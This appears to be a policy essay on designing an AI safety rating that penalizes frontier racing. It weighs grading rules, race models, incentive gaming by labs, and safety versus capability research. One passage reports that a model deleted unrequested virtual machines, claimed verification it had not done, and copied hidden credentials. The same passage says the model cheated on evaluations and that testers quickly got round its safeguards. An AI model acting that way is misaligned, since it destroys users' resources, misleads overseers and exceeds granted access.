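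Another option is a **cap on the grade** when a company advances the frontier without meeting a stated safety condition. For example, a company that set a record without first letting outside experts test the model could get no more than a C (2.00), however good its other practices. A company that met the condition could advance as far as it liked. This mostly benefits careful leaders, especially richer ones if the condition is expensive to meet. Companies would try to meet the condition without real scrutiny, by giving friendly testers a few days with the model, and they would lobby for a condition they already satisfied. A cap also stops deterring a company that has already hit it, because a second record would not lower its grade further.

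A rater could instead penalize a company for exceeding **its own published limit**. The company couldn't call that standard unfair, but the rule would reward companies with loose limits and, above all, those with none. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, so they would have no limit to exceed. The four leading companies have already loosened their pledges to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause, but only if developers in several countries stopped at the same time. A company acting alone could not break a limit with that condition. For the rule to work, a rater would have to fix each company's limit well before the release it applied to, and treat a missing or vague limit as a failure.

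To compare the rules, suppose that in one year Anthropic raises the record by six points, while Meta gains ten points and xAI gains twelve, but neither reaches the old record. These gains and the penalty sizes are invented.

| Rule | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.66 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 off for each point above the record | 2.06 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 off for each point gained | 2.06 | 0.32 | 0 |
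| Cap of 2.00 for a record that fails the safety condition | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 off for exceeding its own limit, if all three do | 1.66 | 0.32 | 0 |

The cap is the hardest rule for a slow, careless developer to benefit from. Under it, Anthropic can't fall below Meta no matter how many points it adds, and it can avoid the cap entirely by meeting the condition. But xAI would lose nothing if it set the next record without any testing, because its score of 0.65 is already below the cap of 2.00. Lowering the cap to an F would fix this, but it would also put Anthropic behind Mistral if Anthropic ever failed the condition. That result is easier to defend than a low rank for speed alone, because Anthropic could have met the condition. It would still be hard to explain to someone who used the rating to choose the more careful supplier.

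### What race models imply for publishing who leads

Any rule that depends on the record requires the rater to say who holds it, and some theory suggests that this information is dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

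Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important quantity, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team gains one point by dropping every precaution, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and much less if they range from 0 to 3.

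When everybody's capability is public, the danger depends on how far the best team leads the second. Call the lead Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore afford precautions only up to the point where these two values are equal:

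s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

When e is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If its lead shrinks to 0.3, the chance rises to 70%. A penalty that slowed only the leader would therefore make disaster more likely by shrinking its lead, even if the second team were inherently at least as careful.

The paper's formulas also show how the average danger changes with what the teams know. For two teams, they give these chances of disaster:

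| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but labs know something about their own abilities, so the last two columns matter more for a rating. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close. Both situations become rarer as the range of capability grows, but the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close, so public information is usually more dangerous. The exception, in the third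 row, is that publishing capabilities makes the race safer if enmity is low and skill counts for little.

Taken literally, the model is a reason not to publish who leads when the race is close, as it is now among the top American labs. But it assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption. Robert Trager is also one of the reviewers who grade companies for the AI Safety Index. In this version, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and luck plays a part:

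chance that A wins = e^(m × A's score) / (e^(m × A's score) + e^(m × B's score))

In this formula, e is the constant, about 2.718, and m sets how decisive a lead is. If m is 1, a state that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. If m is 5, it wins more than 99% of the time, which is close to the original model.

The result on information then mostly reverses, and public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are close still cut safety to win, but those that discover they are far apart compete less, and this second effect is larger at lower values of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the race for the atomic bomb as an example of the effect of uncertainty. American scientists worried that Germany might build the bomb first, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he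 known that Germany would fail.

People disagree about how decisive the AI race is. The record changed hands several times in 2025 without giving anyone a permanent advantage, which suggests that m is low. A company that believes the first lab to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently would think m is high and act accordingly.

A rating based on released models would give the labs very little new information, since Epoch AI and Arena already publish scores. A rating that revealed the strength of unreleased models would add much more, and the warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies best to that kind. A rater could reduce the danger by publishing such figures some months late, or by giving leads in broad bands, so that two close rivals don't find out exactly how close they are. Large leads are safer to announce, at least in these race models, because they give the runner-up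 a reason to stop trying.

Theoretical results are also mixed on whether it is dangerous for a laggard to catch up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that subsidizing a leader is generally safer than subsidizing a laggard, because helping the laggard brings it into closer competition. A penalty on the leader would also narrow the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, finds that catching up can instead reduce the shared risk. This happens when the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, because the laggard will cut corners to gamble for an advantage unless it catches up. If the rivals are less hostile or the laggard is weaker, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A rater would have to know which case applied before deciding that keeping laggards behind was good for safety.

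### When sanctions backfire

In these models nobody can punish a careless competitor. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), which was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, added that possibility. In its model, two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and takes precautions that slightly reduce its payoff. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been doing better.

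If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the results fall into three zones:

- When p is above 78%, cutting corners is so dangerous that developers choose safety without any outside pressure.
- When p is between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone was safe, but the unsafe strategy spreads anyway.
- When p is below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk to the developers as a group.

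The 33% comes from 1 − 1/s, with s = 1.5. An unsafe developer makes gains 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and keeps them with probability 1 − p, so it gains more on average when 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below about 33%.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers give up some of their own speed either to slow down an unsafe rival or to speed up a safe one. In the middle zone, sanctions usually reduced unsafe behavior at least as well as rewards did. Rewards did better only when the giver lost a lot of speed and the receiver gained even more. Even inefficient sanctions could work. In an extreme case where the punisher lost as much speed as it took away and both developers stopped, safe behavior still won throughout the middle zone.

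In the low-risk zone, sanctions backfired when they were easy to impose and had a large effect. They suppressed fast development that would have left the developers better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards didn't have this effect, so they recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

The model supports penalizing carelessness more than it supports penalizing acceleration. Its sanctions fall only on developers that skip precautions, and careful developers are rewarded with more speed. A penalty for frontier contribution would slow down whoever was in front, including a developer that had taken every precaution. In the model, that penalty would fall on the players who are supposed to impose the sanctions.

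The low-risk zone is also much too large for anyone worried about catastrophe. When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the zone includes a 30% chance of disaster, because the model includes only the developer's own loss. If it also included a loss to everyone else of ten times what a safe developer would normally gain, the zone's upper boundary would fall from 33% to about 4%. Sanctions would be excessive only below that level, so the case against them would be much weaker.

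### Evidence from polluting companies

Investors who avoid polluters face a similar problem. Hartzmark and Shue (2024) found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that raising polluting companies' cost of capital, the return they have to offer to raise money, tends to make them dirtier. Investors who refuse to hold these companies' shares or bonds aim to raise that cost and so give them a reason to clean up. The study used data from 2002 to 2020 and sorted companies by greenhouse gas emissions per million dollars of revenue. By that measure, the dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much as the cleanest fifth, which averaged 5 tons.

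When the cost of capital rose by one percentage point, companies in the dirtiest fifth emitted 6.2 more tons per million dollars of revenue. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, other measures of financing costs gave increases of four to five tons. Companies that fell into financial distress increased their emissions by 40 to 75 tons. The cleanest companies hardly changed their emissions in either case. Because a company's emissions might also affect its financing, Hartzmark and Shue looked at shocks to whole industries too and found the same pattern.

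Their explanation is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later. Suppose a dirty project pays $6 million a year forever, and a clean one pays $3 million next year and grows by 3% a year. At a cost of capital of 6%, both are worth $100 million. At 7%, the dirty project is worth about $86 million and the clean one $75 million. A company under financial pressure therefore has more reason to pick the dirty one. A lab that found it harder to raise money might similarly cut safety research that would take years to produce benefits, and bring forward its next release.

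But the effect is small compared with what these companies already emit. If the dirtiest fifth emits 261 times 5 tons, or about 1,300 tons per million dollars, then 6.2 tons is an increase of about half a percent. Even the increases during financial distress are only 3% to 6%. The study measures emissions per dollar of revenue, so a company whose sales fell by more than half a percent after the one-point rise would emit less in total. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in financing costs would shrink a polluter's total emissions, and they don't claim that avoiding polluters does more harm than good overall. *Climate Capitalists* describes an opposing effect, in which cheaper capital for clean equipment lets cleaner companies lower their prices and take customers from dirtier ones.

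The comparison with AI labs has other weaknesses. The study covers all kinds of changes in financing costs, and economists still disagree about whether sustainable investing has changed those costs much. There is even less reason to think a bad grade for acceleration would make it harder for a leading lab to raise money, since investors may well see a large frontier contribution as good news. Shrinking also reduces a polluter's emissions, but a lab that shrinks may just lose its customers to a less careful rival.

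Another finding in the study applies more easily to AI labs. Sustainable investors mostly rewarded large percentage cuts in emissions, so companies that were already clean got credit for tiny improvements, while the dirtiest companies got little for much larger ones. Investors still held relatively few of the dirtiest companies' shares even after those companies had cut emissions substantially. A safety rating that focused on who comes first could have the same problem. If Mistral published a full safety framework and let outsiders test its models, it might still finish last or nearly last. To give Mistral a reason to do this, a rater would have to report the improvement as prominently as the rank.

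## What companies would hide if releases and statements were scored

If a rating scored model releases and executives' statements about AGI, a company could improve its score without slowing down. It could keep its best model for its own staff, and its chief executive could stop mentioning the race. A rater looking for signs of racing would naturally start with releases and statements, because anyone can see them.

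### Dating a release

GPT-5.6 reached different people at different times. OpenAI's staff used it first, in internal testing. A small group of trusted partners got it on June 26, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Bloomberg put their number at 20, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. The public got it on July 9. In August, OpenAI released new versions of two of the family's three models under the same names, while some products kept using the July versions, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

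Dating the release to June 26 would treat a preview for 20 partners as a public release, while dating it to July 9 would credit OpenAI with 13 days of restraint it didn't want. The US government had asked for the limited preview, and OpenAI objected to making such previews routine because they keep the best tools from people who need them. The Commerce Department approved the public launch only after a government testing center had examined the models further, according to *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week*.

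A rater could also count Anthropic's Fable 5 as either one release or two. The company released it on June 9, the government restricted it soon afterwards, and users around the world got it back on July 1, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. GPT-5.6 could count as one release (the family), three (the models) or five (with the August versions).

A clear rule would settle most of this. For example, the rater could date each model from the first day any ordinary customer could use it, and count only models that set a record. But a rule based on customer access wouldn't cover the internal stage. OpenAI mentioned internal testing in its launch announcement but didn't say when it began.

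### Why a company would keep its best model inside

Suppose the best public model scores 145 on a capability index. Over a year, a lab finishes four models that score 150, 155, 160 and 165. Just before the fourth is ready, a rival releases a model that scores 163. The lab can release each model when it is ready, or keep the first three for its own researchers and release only the fourth.

| | Releases all four | Releases only the fourth |
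|---|---|---|
| Lab's releases | 4 | 1 |
| Lab's frontier contribution | 17 points | 2 points |
| Rival's frontier contribution | 3 points | 18 points |
| Best model the lab's researchers have at year's end | 165 | 165 |

The lab built the same models on the same dates in both columns. Hiding three of them improves its results on both measures and makes the rival look like the company that is racing.

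Hiding a model costs money, because customers can't pay for something they can't use. A company probably wouldn't withhold a flagship product for long to avoid a bad grade. But the grade could change closer decisions, such as whether to release a model that is expensive to run, or one that the company expects to replace in two months.

A company can also use a hidden model to speed up its own research. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that while the company was testing the model internally, its researchers each generated more than twice as many tokens a day as they ever had with GPT-5.5. Over six months, the share of research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's own index of progress towards AI that can improve itself, up from 41.7%. OpenAI cautions that heavier use doesn't by itself measure research progress, but it wrote in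 the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, that the model had significantly accelerated its development process during internal deployment. A release score would have missed that acceleration because it happened before the public launch.

Mathematical results occasionally show outsiders how capable internal models have become. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, as The Decoder reported. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem, so elaborate human guidance doesn't explain the results. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a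 new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem.

These results show that the best internal models are ahead of the public ones, but not by how many months. Companies can also spend far more computing power on a problem than a customer would. Not every famous result needed a secret model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* describes how an Anthropic employee announced a Fable-generated counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. In all these cases, the company wanted people to know about the result. If raters penalized internal progress whenever it became visible, companies would have a reason to publish fewer such results.

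A score based on releases would also miss a company slowing down. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had launched Astra shortly before, so a rater counting releases would have seen no slowdown. The eleven-day halt may not have delayed the next model much, but it was the kind of restraint the rating would be meant to encourage.

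### What outsiders lose when a model stays inside

Releasing a model exposes it to outsiders. Before GPT-5.6 went public, Britain's AI Security Institute found ways around its cybersecurity safeguards within hours, and OpenAI says it fixed them before the launch. METR said the model cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. Users reported that it deleted files without permission, though an OpenAI employee replied that this was very rare and came from unsafe configurations. The Center for AI Safety collected all these findings within weeks of the release.

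Companies also tend to publish what they know when they release something. The OpenAI system card describes several cases of misbehavior during internal use. In one, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it wiped three others without asking. In another, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. It also searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine to keep a job running. OpenAI found that the model's rate of seriously objectionable actions like these was low, but higher than GPT-5.5's.

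A company that never released the model might never have published any of this. California's SB 53 also links disclosure to release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI (listed in the index as xAI) may have broken that law by launching Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. A penalty for releasing models would therefore discourage the event that prompts most public scrutiny.

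Kokotajlo argues more broadly against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thinks there is a good chance someone will train AGI by the end of the decade. By default, he expects the company to keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger systems. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, without the many outside experts who might catch their mistakes. A similarly small group would control a very powerful technology while almost everyone else, including most of the government, didn't know it existed.

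He proposes that companies publish their most important internal measurements and let employees talk about how they use AI internally. He would also have them give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use.

Kokotajlo once worried that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out about the milestones even if the American public doesn't. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

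One reader objected that the proposed measures could greatly speed up other developers by pointing them to the right research, helping them raise money and letting them copy the models. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already, while everyone else lacks a credible source and can dismiss the reports as hype. The objector agreed that more openness would probably increase spending on safety, but still saw some ways it could go wrong. He thought it would be better for information to flow from reckless companies to careful ones than the other way. Careful companies may also guard their secrets better, so a demand for openness could put them at a disadvantage.

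Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the rival. Holding Claude back from the public would probably slow MiniMax, which was copying it on a large scale. It would do less to slow Google, which has its own record of advances. It would not slow Anthropic's own researchers, who would still have the model. A penalty for releases makes the most sense if the main danger is that others will copy or misuse a model, and the least if it is AI speeding up AI research inside the company that built it.

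### The heart surgery report cards

Surgeons faced a similar incentive in the 1990s. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. Officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases wouldn't look incompetent.

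Officials could adjust surgeons' scores only for the risks they could see, and surgeons knew more about their patients than any database recorded. A surgeon could therefore get a better score by turning away patients who were sicker than their records showed. Even if the adjustment was perfectly fair on average, a few unlucky deaths could put a surgeon at the bottom of a public list.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, covering nearly 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients and about 970,000 elderly bypass patients. They judged how ill patients were beforehand by how much hospital care each had needed in the previous year, then compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania with that in other states.

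The most useful step was to study heart attack patients as well as bypass patients. Surgeons can decline most bypass operations because they are planned, but a heart attack is an emergency, and the nearest hospital usually has to take the patient. If bypass patients were healthier than before and heart attack patients were not, surgeons were probably choosing patients differently.

Bypass patients in the two states did become healthier, by about 4% to 5% relative to other states, but heart attack patients didn't. The chance that a heart attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%, and all of the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients got fewer angioplasties, which open an artery without major surgery.

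Sicker patients did worse. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points (the average for all heart attack patients was 9.4%), and they also had more repeat heart attacks. Healthier patients gained only slightly. Hospitals spent more on both groups, although the increase was not statistically significant when the comparison was limited to three neighboring states.

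Dranove and colleagues found that the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point among people who had surgery, but argued that it fell because the patients were healthier. Looking only at these patients would have made the report cards seem successful. Earlier researchers had found similar improvements and credited the report cards with better care.

The study covers at most the first four years of the report cards, and hospitals might have improved over a longer period. One good effect of the cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may treat them better. The Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites later work in which public report cards led to both patient selection and better quality. Private report cards seemed to do neither, so publicity both makes a rating work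 and gives those rated a reason to game it.

A company chooses which models to release, much as surgeons choose which patients to operate on, and it knows much more about those models than the rater does. A rater could record an improvement when releases slowed, even if the company's internal models were advancing faster than ever.

The comparison isn't exact. A surgeon who turns someone away leaves that person with worse care, whereas a company that withholds a model good at hacking may protect the public. There are also far fewer models than patients, so no rater could detect selection with the statistics that Dranove and colleagues used. But their main recommendation still applies. They suggested reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation, because doctors can't easily choose who gets ill. For AI labs, that means counting every model a company uses, including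 models it doesn't sell access to.

### Boasts, forecasts, warnings and lobbying

Companies can change their statements even more easily than their release dates. The kind of statement also matters for a rating. A company may boast to customers or investors that it is ahead, or forecast what AI will be able to do and when, whoever builds it. It may also warn that AI could go badly, or lobby a government to do something or to leave the company alone.

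Real statements often do several of these things at once. OpenAI's figures on how much GPT-5.6 was speeding up its research appeared in a product launch and read like a boast. The Center for AI Safety cited them in describing an intense race between OpenAI and Anthropic. But they are also some of the best public evidence about AI automating AI research. If a rater penalized OpenAI for publishing them, the company could leave such figures out of its next launch, and outsiders would know less about the kind of progress that worries them most.

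Forecasts are also a poor sign of racing. Kokotajlo predicted AGI within the decade to argue for more openness and caution, but a company could use the same prediction to pitch investors. A rater who searched executives' speeches for confident talk about AGI couldn't tell the two uses apart without judging each speaker's motives.

A penalty for AGI talk would also work against the AI Safety Index's indicator that rewards frank talk about extreme risks. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators in its domain evenly, this one could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07 points, so even a small penalty would outweigh it. Amodei would lose marks for warning of catastrophe, because his warnings assume that very powerful AI is coming, while Mistral's leaders would lose nothing for playing down the risks.

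Rewarding cautious statements has the opposite weakness, since they are easy to make. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' conduct, including their positions on legislation. A leader can just as easily promise conditional support for a pause and expect never to have to keep that promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed such support, but none of them had promised to go first, or said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

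Lobbying is the easiest of the four to score fairly, because a company's position on a particular bill is usually on record and can affect what the law requires. The institute already includes lobbying, and advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated commitments to safety.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Supporting a slowdown can also get a company sued. On September 12, 2026, Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs want to represent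 paying subscribers nationwide.

The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, giving customers less for their money. This is awkward for a rater because the alleged deal took place largely in the open. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the complaint is about companies "publicly agreeing" to slow down, so the executives' statements are a large part of the evidence against the companies.

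These are only allegations, and the companies didn't immediately respond to them. Four executives saying similar things on the same day may not legally amount to an agreement, but even an unsuccessful lawsuit can make a company's lawyers nervous. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

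A rater who gave labs credit for endorsing a joint slowdown would be encouraging executives to make the kind of statement that got them sued. The promise "we will stop if you stop" is a good test of whether a lab means it when it blames its rivals for the race, but it is especially risky legally because it sounds like an offer to make a deal with them.

The complaint suggests a safer kind of statement to reward. The subscribers say they don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A rater could give credit for supporting a specific law that would bind every developer, and for limits that a company adopts alone, because neither requires an understanding with a competitor.

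### Making it harder to gain by hiding

The most direct remedy is to count internal models. The rater would date each model from when a company's staff began using it widely, not from its public launch. The lab with four models in the example would then gain nothing by keeping three of them internal, because its contribution would be 17 points either way. The rater could also record pauses in training, so OpenAI would get credit for its halt in September.

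Someone would have to define "a model" and "widely". OpenAI's staff used an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol before the final one, and a company could call every internal model unfinished. A workable rule might start counting from the day when, say, a hundred employees could use a model for their normal work, whatever the company called it.

Honest answers would be harder to get. The Future of Life Institute's survey has three questions about internal deployment, but four of the nine companies didn't return it. A company that answered truthfully could score worse than one that didn't answer. To avoid that, the rater could assume that a silent company's internal models were ahead of its public ones by the largest gap any other company had admitted to. This would be unfair to some companies, but any of them could correct it by answering. Publishing the answers some months late would limit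 how much they helped rivals, a concern companies also cite when they redact outside assessments.

Employees could provide a check, since they know which models they use. Whistleblowing accounts for three of the four governance indicators in the AI Safety Index, or an eighth of the overall score if reviewers weighted everything evenly. But a good whistleblowing policy isn't enough on its own. The Future of Life Institute thought Meta's was reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the person who signs it from criticizing the company.

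Whistleblower protection mainly covers people who report danger or lawbreaking, and having a strong unreleased model is neither. An employee who told a rater about one might just be leaking a trade secret. Companies would have to explicitly permit such disclosures, as Kokotajlo proposes, perhaps limited to a few facts such as whether a stronger model exists and how many people use it. A rater could reasonably score whether a company's contracts allow this. Allowing it would be a small burden for a careful company and would make false answers to the survey much riskier.

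The rater could stop grading a company's statements and instead grade its conduct against them. Amodei's warnings would not affect Anthropic's score, but Anthropic would lose marks if it then lobbied against a law requiring the precautions he had called for. A company that said it tested models before its staff used them widely would lose marks if an employee showed that it hadn't.

This would still give companies a reason to promise less, just as penalizing them for exceeding their own limits would. The rater could reduce the problem by asking every company each year whether it has a stronger model than the ones it sells, who can stop staff from using that model, and what would make the company slow down. The rater would publish the answers beside what the company later did, and note any refusal to answer. Companies should also be able to change their minds, provided they announce the change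 before acting on it. Otherwise a lab that learned its model was more dangerous than it had thought would be better off keeping quiet.

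## Telling safety research from capability research

To credit safety research and penalize capability research, a rater has to sort a company's projects into the two kinds. The rater could avoid having to identify capability research by penalizing only finished models, since anything a safety project added to a model's ability would count toward the company's frontier contribution. But the rater would still have to decide which projects deserve safety credit, and a score based on the company's own models would not count capability gains that rivals made using its published methods.

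Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because much of it also makes models more useful. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably may stop it from doing harm, but customers will also pay for that reliability.

### The case of human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark the ones they prefer. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to write answers the reward model scores highly. This lets people teach behavior they can recognize but can't easily write down as rules.

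Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he expected simple versions to run into trouble eventually, because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study the failures and build something better, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to at the time thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical. His colleagues had RLHF working on language models by 2019 and later made it ready for products. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

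Christiano still thinks the work was worth doing. He guesses that his part in RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days and put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten. He argues that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also argues that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress more abrupt when they realized their mistake.

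Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, was baffled by this. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities. He also doubted that others had been about to do the same, because no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

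Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The two then came closer to agreeing on how much investment ChatGPT had attracted. Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to that. They disagreed more about timing. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1–4 weeks. Habryka thought the delay would have been 8–16 weeks, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building AGI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would mean RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least 4–8 weeks.

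During this debate, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. One reader had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF could determine whether a product sells. Another reader thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

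So two well-informed people looking back at a famous case disagreed about the acceleration by a factor of about five. A rater grading OpenAI in 2019 would have had to guess both the acceleration and the benefits in advance. Christiano concedes that he misjudged the benefits. Most of the follow-up research that RLHF was supposed to make possible didn't work well on models like GPT-3, and he had expected debate to start working on models about 100 times smaller than it needed. Safety researchers could have waited and worked on something else. He also thinks the stronger complaint against him is that safety-minded people helped to train language models at all. A rater looking only at the RLHF papers would miss that help.

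### Oversight research that is scored on performance

A more recent case comes from scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Researchers can't yet test this with superhuman models, so they let a weak model play the part of the human supervisor. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The usual measure of success is:

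performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's answers instead, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers spent seven days on the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23%. Its Claude agents reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

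This is a serious safety question, because people may one day be the weak supervisors. But the score rises whenever the strong model does its task better, so it measures capability as well as safety progress. A company could use the same methods to train models in fields where correct answers are expensive to collect. The experiment used small models, with about four billion and half a billion parameters, so it may not have accelerated anything yet. A rater would still have no obvious way to divide the 97% between safety and capability.

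### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to settle arguments like these by measuring which safety benchmarks a company could improve on just by building a stronger model. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. Each model's weighted total became its capability score, and these scores accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much weaker Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86.

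They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behavior.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
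| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (used in oversight research) | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks people write to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
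| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first five safety benchmarks in the table were hardly distinct from capability benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem.

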